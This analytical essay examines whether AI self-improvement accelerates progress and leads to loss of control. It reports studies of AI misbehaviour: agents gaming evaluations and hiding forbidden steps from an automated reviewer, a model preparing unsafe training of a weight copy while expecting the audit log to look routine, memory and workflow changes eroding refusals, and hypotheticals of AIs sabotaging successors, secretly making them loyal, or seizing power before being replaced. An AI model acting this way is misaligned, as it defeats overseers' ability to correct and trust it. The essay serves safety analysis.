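Even if the pace of AI research has doubled, it won't necessarily double again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of computing power would stop extra research labour from speeding up progress, but that a shortage could still have this effect later.

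## When automated research would keep accelerating

A research speed-up of 1.7 could be a one-time gain or the start of a longer acceleration. Suppose a new coding agent doubles the amount of research a team can do, and nothing else changes. The team makes discoveries faster for a while, but it also uses up the easy ones sooner, so its progress slows again. If the discoveries also lead to a better agent, which does still more research, the gain can lead to further gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps getting faster without any more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

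A temporary spurt can look much like sustained acceleration while it is happening. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive steps in a training run, progress may be very fast for a few months, but by Amdahl's law the cost of the run can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, since AI will probably help more with software whose performance is easy to check.

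### The growth model

Most analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much added effort speeds up progress. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers improve the software half as fast once it is four times as efficient.

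If the research effort is fixed, progress slows whenever β is above zero. The team that doubled its output once would at first progress 1.5 times as fast, but would be back at its original pace once its software was 2.3 times as efficient.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^λ × *A*^(−β), which is *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1, keeps a constant pace if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, *r*.

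Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which divides the time for the next doubling by the same factor. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | The same | 15% longer |
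| First three doublings (months) | 6, 5.6, 5.2 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6.9, 7.9 |
| Time for ten doublings (months) | 45 | 60 | 121 |
| Time for twenty doublings (months) | 67 | 120 | 605 |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, about 90 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.933)). If the model held throughout, the software would become infinitely efficient after seven and a half years. That can't happen, so the model must stop describing reality at some earlier point, though it could describe it well until then.

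There is little warning in the first few years. After ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, the accelerating company is only 15 months ahead of one whose pace never changed. It reaches twenty doublings in a little over half the time the other company takes.

The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three areas of AI. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times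 as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With the same λ/β but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise would take about three years.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has observed AI doing all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the estimates come from years when people did the work. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

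Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, later based an estimate on computer vision. Erdil and colleagues used data on chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared several branches of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. The table gives the figures as Tadepalli reports them.

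| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1–4 | Growth of efficiency and of research inputs in several areas |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
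| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimate for language models looks like the best evidence for acceleration because it concerns the right kind of AI and its whole range is above 1. But its data are weak, because Ho and Whitfill had no direct count of the people whose work improved the software and instead counted people who had published papers in each field.

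Computing power also grew rapidly in the same years. If some of the apparent software progress depended on that growth, the estimates of *r* are too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and that a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. These omissions would make the estimates too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for runaway growth. That seems right, given how many of the ranges extend to 2 or more.

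Tadepalli modifies the standard model to distinguish quality from quantity. The standard version implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, and separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Acceleration requires both to grow fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed workforce of AI researchers is spread over more tasks.

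Tadepalli estimates that capability is growing easily fast enough to keep research accelerating, with returns of 3.45, and that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. It reflects input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. People always keep some of the tasks in this model, so self-sustaining acceleration in it doesn't require AI to design its successors alone.

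Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more research each gain in ability has to produce. Raising a model's score by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires software about 15% more efficient. If *r* is 1, the better model has to increase research effort by about 15% for the next point to come as quickly as the last. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over that period, as they estimated in the spring, their productivity would have risen by only 9% per point.

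The loop was therefore probably too weak, on average, to sustain itself over that period, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff about nine times as productive over the same 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a larger, twelvefold gain in October, but that was for a newer model that presumably scored higher, and the figure came from the informal polls that METR distrusts.

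### Whether experiments need more chips

The model so far includes only the part of research that AI can do by thinking. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and a thousand times as many of them might just wait longer for the same chips. Whether this would stop the acceleration depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for an answer in how companies had divided their spending between researchers and computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of this response. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of chips leads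 a company to use 2% more chips per researcher. Either input can largely replace the other if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either limits research output if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that researchers can readily replace computing power. They then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest model. Models had grown so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became cheaper. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

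If the elasticity is above 1, acceleration requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If it is below 1, acceleration would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, research keeps accelerating only if λ multiplied by researchers' share of the research effort exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that share would have to exceed five-sixths. As a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the share were one-third, the accelerating case in the first table would slow down instead. Limits on computing power could therefore stop the acceleration even if researchers can replace a fair amount of it.

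We can't tell from the data which elasticity is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption held the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's very different estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Some of the gap may come from how each source defines an experiment.

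Small test models could ease the shortage of computing power if their results carry over to large ones. The computing power needed for one full-sized experiment can run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size. This would be a large one-time gain, but progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such predictions, though small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in ever larger models.

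More efficient software doesn't obviously help either. It reduces the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion, so if companies respond by training more powerful models, they will need larger experiments too. As Davidson has argued, Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen with a thousand times as many AI researchers.

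Ho and Whitfill propose replacing this guesswork with experiments. A company could, for example, randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone collects this evidence, we don't know how far to lower Tadepalli's 49% to account for experimental computing power, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, and including it could raise the figure again.

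### Chips, data and training time

Companies won't hold their hardware fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better AI can pay for more. This adds a feedback loop, but a slower one, because new chips and factories usually take years.

If computing power stopped growing, software progress might slow sharply too. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that improve efficiency only in large models accounted for a factor of 2,700, and the rest for a factor of 2.6. Some of the large-model changes may exist only because companies expected to have more chips, so researchers might find different improvements if they had to work with a fixed supply.

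Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Much of AI research is similar, because an agent can quickly test whether a change makes training faster. Biology, however, often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI progress might therefore accelerate in AI research, programming and mathematics well before it does elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

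In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord compares the feedback between AI systems to the howl of a microphone placed too near a speaker. The sound takes time to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it is amplified again, so the volume rises in steps. Large training runs currently take three months or more. If AI development cycles always have some minimum length, only a limited number can fit into any period, so growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is.

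Even with a minimum cycle length, growth could seem explosive to anyone living through it. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up as AI shortens each cycle, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. In the accelerating example, the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings. If every further doubling needed a new three-month training run, the pace would settle at twice its starting level. But some improvements, such as further post-training of an existing model, don't need a new run from scratch, and more efficient training could shorten the runs.

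### If the acceleration levels off

OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety framework, as quoted by Transformer, that a concentrated burst of capability gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Of the arguments for a separate entry, this one depends most on self-sustaining acceleration, for which the evidence is uncertain. Estimates of *r* cluster around the threshold of 1, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent a runaway process even if *r* is well above that. A company that lists self-improvement only because it fears an intelligence explosion is therefore basing the entry on something that may never happen.

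But progress can speed up greatly even when *r* is below 1. Take the slowing example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, and suppose automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The pace rises fourfold (10^0.6), so the first doubling takes a month and a half instead of six. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the pace is back at its old level after ten doublings, or about 30 months. By then the software is about a thousand times as efficient, in half the time it would have taken at the old pace.

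The initial jump could be much larger than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. Most of the AI researchers would have few chips for experiments, so useful research would grow less than the number of researchers.

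A limited speed-up also makes a lead more valuable. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, a company that is six months ahead has software twice as efficient as its rival's. If both companies then progress four times as fast and the lead is still six months, the leader's software is sixteen times as efficient.

The rest of the case for a separate entry doesn't depend on speed. An AI system that designs its own successors makes design decisions that people would otherwise make, whether *r* is 0.75 or 1.2. AI that designs its successors slowly could stay below a capability threshold based on speed, like Anthropic's, and research could accelerate rapidly without crossing a threshold based on autonomy if people still choose the experiments.

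## Whether self-improvement leads to loss of control

People who no longer design AI systems might still be able to correct them or switch them off. The usual argument that they would lose this power too has four steps:

1. Automated research makes AI's abilities grow faster than people can test and understand them.
2. Flaws in one generation of AI pass to the next, or grow.
3. People come to rely on AI to check AI.
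4. The chance of losing control therefore rises sharply.

Fast research and reliance on AI checkers could keep people from catching flaws that a model inherits from its predecessor. The argument can start from a model that has learned to cheat on tests and whose successor picks up the habit. It doesn't require an AI that hates people or has a secret plan.

### Whether abilities would outrun testing

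Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and needs four months to test each one. If research then doubles in speed, the developer finishes a model every three months, and the testers fall another month behind with each model. They could keep up if AI also halved testing time. Much of testing is the kind of well-specified work that AI does well.

Faster tests only help if people know what to test for. Conitzer points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. For example, reasoning models tend to talk themselves out of following their own safety rules. Existing tests can also stop being useful, as METR's time-horizon tasks nearly did with Mythos Preview.

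The claim about testing combines two problems. People may not have enough time to study a model, or they may be unable to understand it no matter how long they have. Conitzer's three levels of outcome help separate these problems.

At the lowest level, where a "supercharged" version of today's AI stays mostly digital, testing could easily fall behind, but people could still make sense of the results. They can tell whether a program has broken into a server, and a computer can check a proof line by line. A pause would let testers catch up.

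At the middle level, AI runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow. Nobody can fit a whole industry into a sealed test environment, so overseers would see much of the AI's behaviour for the first time in the real world, where mistakes are harder to undo. But factories take a while to build, which gives people some time to object.

At the highest level, AI understands the world through concepts that people don't have. Conitzer compares people to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The owner may sincerely want the dog's opinion, but the dog couldn't give a useful one even with another ten years to think. So the pace of research hardly matters at this level. Monitoring might fail too. Conitzer cites a fictional story by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about an AI takeover, in which the AI begins to think in something like a different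 language and safeguards against bad thoughts no longer detect them.

Some people doubt that the highest level is possible, because they believe human intelligence can eventually understand anything. Conitzer is less sure. He imagines aliens who can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but never think of the wheel, because they have no intuition for the subject. People may understand quantum physics in the same limited way. Anthropic's June article describes a much milder outcome, arguing that even after full self-improvement, bottlenecks such as the time it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects would still set the pace of most people's lives.

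Nobody knows which level a successful self-improvement process would reach. At the lowest level, abilities could well grow faster than developers can test them, but a developer could solve that problem by slowing down. The highest level may never be reached, but if it were, slowing down wouldn't be enough.

### Whether flaws pass from one generation to the next

A simple model makes the claim about flaws more exact. Let *F* be the number of flaws in one generation. Let *p* be the average number of flaws that each of them causes in the next generation, after any corrections, and let *n* be the number of entirely new flaws. Then:

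*F* in the next generation = *p* × *F* + *n*

If *p* is below 1, the number of flaws settles at *n* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *p* is 1 or more, the number keeps growing. Starting from 40 flaws, with 10 new ones each generation, a *p* of 0.5 gives 30, 25 and 22.5 flaws in the next three generations, and eventually 20. A *p* of 1.2 gives 58, 80 and 106. So flaws can pass from one generation to the next without building up, if something removes them quickly enough. Even a constant number of flaws could become more dangerous, because the same flaw can do more damage in a more capable system.

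Experiments have tested parts of this process, mostly in agents that change themselves rather than build successors. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps in which it does a job).

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks and data. Every model did worse on safety tests afterwards, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models tracked through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training then raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

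Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it practised on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies that had worked. With those strategies in view, it refused 54.4%, or 66.9% when told to treat its memories as references rather than rules. In a simulation of customer service, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It apparently learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

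The workflow result is the oddest, because the new workflow looked harmless. An automatic search for better coding performance produced a workflow that made three attempts at each problem and combined them into one answer. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful one when the request was for malicious software. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

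Later evaluations, including *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also compare agents with and without self-evolution. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison stricter by pairing each evolving agent with one that faced the same tests but couldn't change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The evolving agents did ordinary tasks, received feedback and updated their instructions, memory or tools. In one case an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if someone asked it to.

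The evolved agents completed 47% of the later tasks, against 36% for their partners. To compare their safety, Das and colleagues searched for tests that the evolved agent would fail and its partner would pass. Evolved agents failed 43.9% of the resulting 720 tests and their partners failed none, but this overstates the difference because of how the tests were found. Across all 3,435 candidate tests tried during the search, evolved agents failed 1,105 (32%) and their partners 833 (24%), a much smaller but still clear difference.

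An agent can also save an unsafe skill without acting on it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agent and self-improvement method, in experiments that exposed the agents to malicious tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a later session, and 15 then caused harm. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), new copies of an agent often acted on misaligned notes that an earlier copy had left in memory.

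A successor may also learn from data that its predecessor has written, which is another way for flaws to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect called "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a second model on the numbers alone. Checking this data for references to cats would turn up none, but the second model sometimes becomes fond of cats too, and not only when someone asks for its favourite animal.

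The effect appeared reliably in several of OpenAI's models and in smaller open ones. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers who train all of a successor's weights might avoid the problem. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the cause in its models is hard to establish.

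The experiment closest to real successor-building is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Only about 2,400 training examples were enough to bring its alignment scores close to those of the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So one Claude model made another safer, at least on those ten measures. But the experiment covered only one step of successor-building, and people had chosen which failures to correct. It provides no evidence about flaws that nobody was measuring.

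In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead simulated agents that might corrupt a model on purpose. They ran 13 models through 400 cases, a quarter of them about "autonomous misevolution", in which an agent develops its abilities beyond what people have authorised. In one case, the instructions described DeepSeek-V3.2 as the head architect of a project to develop new models and presented alignment as reducing ability. The model copied a set of weights, prepared to train the copy on unsafe answers and noted in its reasoning that the audit log would look routine. The behaviour is alarming, although the instructions had pushed the model towards it.

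| Experiment | How a flaw could pass on | How close it comes to successor-building |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | New weights, trained on the model's own data | Partly: the weights change, but people chose the training method |
| Shao and colleagues, other tests | Saved memories, tools and workflows | An analogue |
| Das and colleagues | Saved instructions, memories and tools | An analogue |
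| *Practice Makes Unsafe* | Saved skills | An analogue |
| Subliminal learning | Data that one model writes for another | Partly: the training is real, but researchers planted a harmless trait |
| Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | Training that another AI designed | Closest: a frontier model, but one step towards goals that people set |
| Huang and colleagues | A harmful training run that an agent prepares | An analogue, with instructions that encourage the failure |

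Flaws can pass from one version of an AI system to the next, and self-training can make a model less safe without anyone intending it. None of these experiments measures *p* over several generations of frontier models. The Opus 4.8 result suggests that *p* could be well below 1 for flaws that developers know how to measure, but we don't know what it is for other flaws.

### Whether AI can check AI

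People already rely on AI to check AI. Claude reviews the code that Claude writes at Anthropic, and METR's investigators used agents to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Yang and colleagues expect this reliance to grow, because people can't evaluate a self-improving system as fast as it develops. They also think human feedback may stop being informative once a model is as good as the people giving it.

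Relying on AI in this way may weaken control, because an AI checker may miss the same flaws as the model it checks. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. If half of each checker's misses are in a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, just over 5% get past both, and adding ten more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring this below 5%. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes a similar danger in training, where a strong model can become confidently wrong in the blind spots of the weaker model that supervises it.

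Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps, but it catches some kinds of flaws more often than others. Das and colleagues built an AI monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one evolved model and its unevolved partner, and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. An agent's written reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it then uses is faulty.

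Optimists reply that AI can also speed up safety research. Anthropic says automated alignment research is increasingly important for safety work to keep pace. In its 2026 trial, agents far outperformed two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The Decoder reports that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. But the "strong" model had only 4 billion weights and its supervisor half a billion, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

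Chen and colleagues found methods that transferred better. For each of the ten failures they studied, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested each method on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

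On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 people had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

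The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, which was also Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers excluded these runs. In a self-improvement loop, an undetected cheat could leave the next generation with a flaw that everyone believed had been fixed.

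Chen and colleagues regard their setting as comparatively safe because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works. Much of alignment lacks such benchmarks. If answers can be checked only by human judgement, and people judge them poorly, they may miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

Conitzer considers fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does all the later research is itself alignment research, and the last that people do. If they get it wrong, they won't be there to correct the later research. He allows one possible exception, an AI that could faithfully simulate the people whose judgement it needed, but this isn't feasible today. A less faithful simulation would be one more part of the AI that people had to get right. If self-improvement goes ahead, Conitzer would rather have automated alignment research than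 nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

His objection is convincing against full automation, but much weaker against what Anthropic has tried so far. In those trials, people chose the problems and the measures of success, and could throw out the results. Under these conditions, AI checkers probably strengthen control. They stop doing so when people can no longer tell whether the measures capture what they care about, which is also when people would find it hardest to manage without AI.

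### Why the risk might rise sharply

Even if AI abilities grow faster than testing can keep up, some flaws pass from one system to the next, and AI checkers miss some of those flaws, the chance of losing control might rise only a little. The argument for a sharp rise depends on these problems making one another worse.

Huang and colleagues' framework shows how that could happen. It scores each model from 0 to 1 on misaligned motives (such as seeking power or flattering users), the ability to do harm, and evading monitoring. It then multiplies the three scores, on the assumption that a loss of control requires all three factors. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The table starts with an invented model in that range and shows several ways its successor could differ.

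| Successor | Motives | Ability | Evasion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the original | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Ability up by half | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| All three up by half | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Ability up by half, the others halved | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

If all three rise together, the product more than triples, but if the successor is more capable, better aligned and less evasive, the product falls. These numbers are not probabilities, and multiplying them is an assumption, though the scores predicted behaviour in the simulations fairly well. Across models, the correlation between a model's score and how often it failed was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. For the misevolution cases it was only 0.51, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation there (0.51² = 0.26).

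The results give some support to both possibilities. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in three Qwen models made them more capable and raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%. But GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which had similar abilities, mainly because GPT-5.2 was less inclined to evade monitoring. Targeted training and monitoring also cut one model's failure rate from 32% to 22% with little loss of general ability. So whether greater ability brings a greater risk of losing control depends on what developers do between generations.

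### Whether an AI would want a successor

The classic argument starts from the claim that an AI would improve itself because greater ability would help it achieve almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this claim in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI might have different goals from its less capable creator and be better at achieving them, so it would threaten an AI creator for the same reasons that it threatens people. A sensible AI would therefore choose not to improve itself. When Salib writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

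The AI might try to avoid the danger by giving its successor the same goal. Salib thinks this would fail, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal the trainer specified. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a simple game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. It had learned to value keys as well as chests. Salib suggests that an AI rewarded for making paper clips might similarly come to care about bending metal. A successor trained with the same reward might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about that instead. The first AI would see this as a disaster, even though paper clip output had gone up.

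Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved version with their own goals. An AI that could align its successor would have no reason to hold back. Salib expects recognition to come first, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk while very few can advance AI research. He expects alignment to come last, because an aligned AI is only one of many possible capable AIs. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

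Progress has since sped up, but the prediction remains untested because developers, not AI systems, decide to build the next model. They use the current model to help build it. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, trained an early Opus 4.8 because researchers assigned it the task. Salib accepts that people might push ahead regardless. In the Lawfare interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he said that the leading laboratories were deliberately building systems to help improve AI. Competition gives them a reason to continue. Conitzer describes one view, that the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company or country does better by starting it. Others at the October event disputed this description.

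Salib's argument may matter more for what an AI would do after receiving such an order. An AI told to build a successor that threatens its own goals might refuse, do the work badly, or secretly give the successor those goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI affects models trained on it, includes a question about the last possibility, in which a model can choose to make its successor loyal to itself while appearing to follow the official specification. A model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do with a real training run, but secretly changing a successor's goals is the right behaviour to watch for.

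Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate to corrupt data and add bugs to code in order to stop people from building more advanced systems. He offers this as a way that AI might save people from themselves. It would also be a loss of control, even though no AI had improved itself.

### Whether an AI could take power first

Some people who accept that an AI would be wary of its successor conclude that it might seize power without improving itself first. To improve itself safely, an AI would have to make sure that a more capable version kept its goals, which might be extremely hard. By the time it could do that, it might already be capable of seizing power. It would then have no need to improve itself first, and it would have good reason to act before people replaced it.

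If this is right, self-improvement could come after the loss of control, or never. But the view assumes that taking power is easier than aligning a successor, and nobody has shown that. The two tasks require different skills, so an AI might become excellent at alignment research, where it can run thousands of experiments, well before it could defeat people who control the power supply. The view also doesn't explain how the AI became so capable. Automated research under human direction is a likely explanation. If so, faster research would have contributed to the danger even though no AI had designed its own successor.

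### How strong the link is

The July break-in showed that loss of control doesn't require self-improvement. A permanent loss might, if a system that people can't stop could come only from a long series of AI-designed successors. But people might also build such a system themselves.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't necessarily lead to loss of control. The process could slow to a halt, or stop at Conitzer's lowest level, while people can still test what it produces. Developers could also pause after each generation until they had found and removed enough flaws.

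Self-improvement is therefore probably linked to loss of control, as I. J. Good suggested with his condition that the machine be docile. The evidence is stronger for some steps in that link than for others. Developers already rely on AI checkers. Testing will probably fall behind if research keeps accelerating and developers don't wait for testing to catch up. The evidence that flaws build up across generations is the weakest, since it comes mostly from agents with bad notes and faulty tools.

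The probability that self-improvement leads to loss of control also depends on how developers go about it, which a single figure can hide. In the invented risk register, the chance of catastrophe through loss of control was 20% if self-improvement happens and 5% if it doesn't. The 20% could be the average of two equally likely cases, one in which careful developers keep the chance at 5%, so that self-improvement adds no risk, and one in which careless developers raise it to 35%, seven times as high.

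## Dangers of self-improvement while humans stay in control

Careful developers might keep AI completely under control through many generations, so that every model does what they ask, builds a successor that does the same, and stops when they tell it to. The invented risk register still included a 0.02 chance of a catastrophe with self-improvement but no loss of control. It didn't include a cause, but there are at least three possible ones. A company or state could use a decisive lead to take power, new weapons could arrive before the defences against them, or rivals could race or attack because they fear each other's lead.

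"Control" here means that the people who run the AI control it. Everyone else may have no say in what those people ask it to do. All three dangers depend more on how fast research goes than on who makes the design decisions, so automated research under human direction could also cause them.

### From a lead in research to political power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available AI is at research. Whoever reaches that point first would therefore progress fastest, and even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it.

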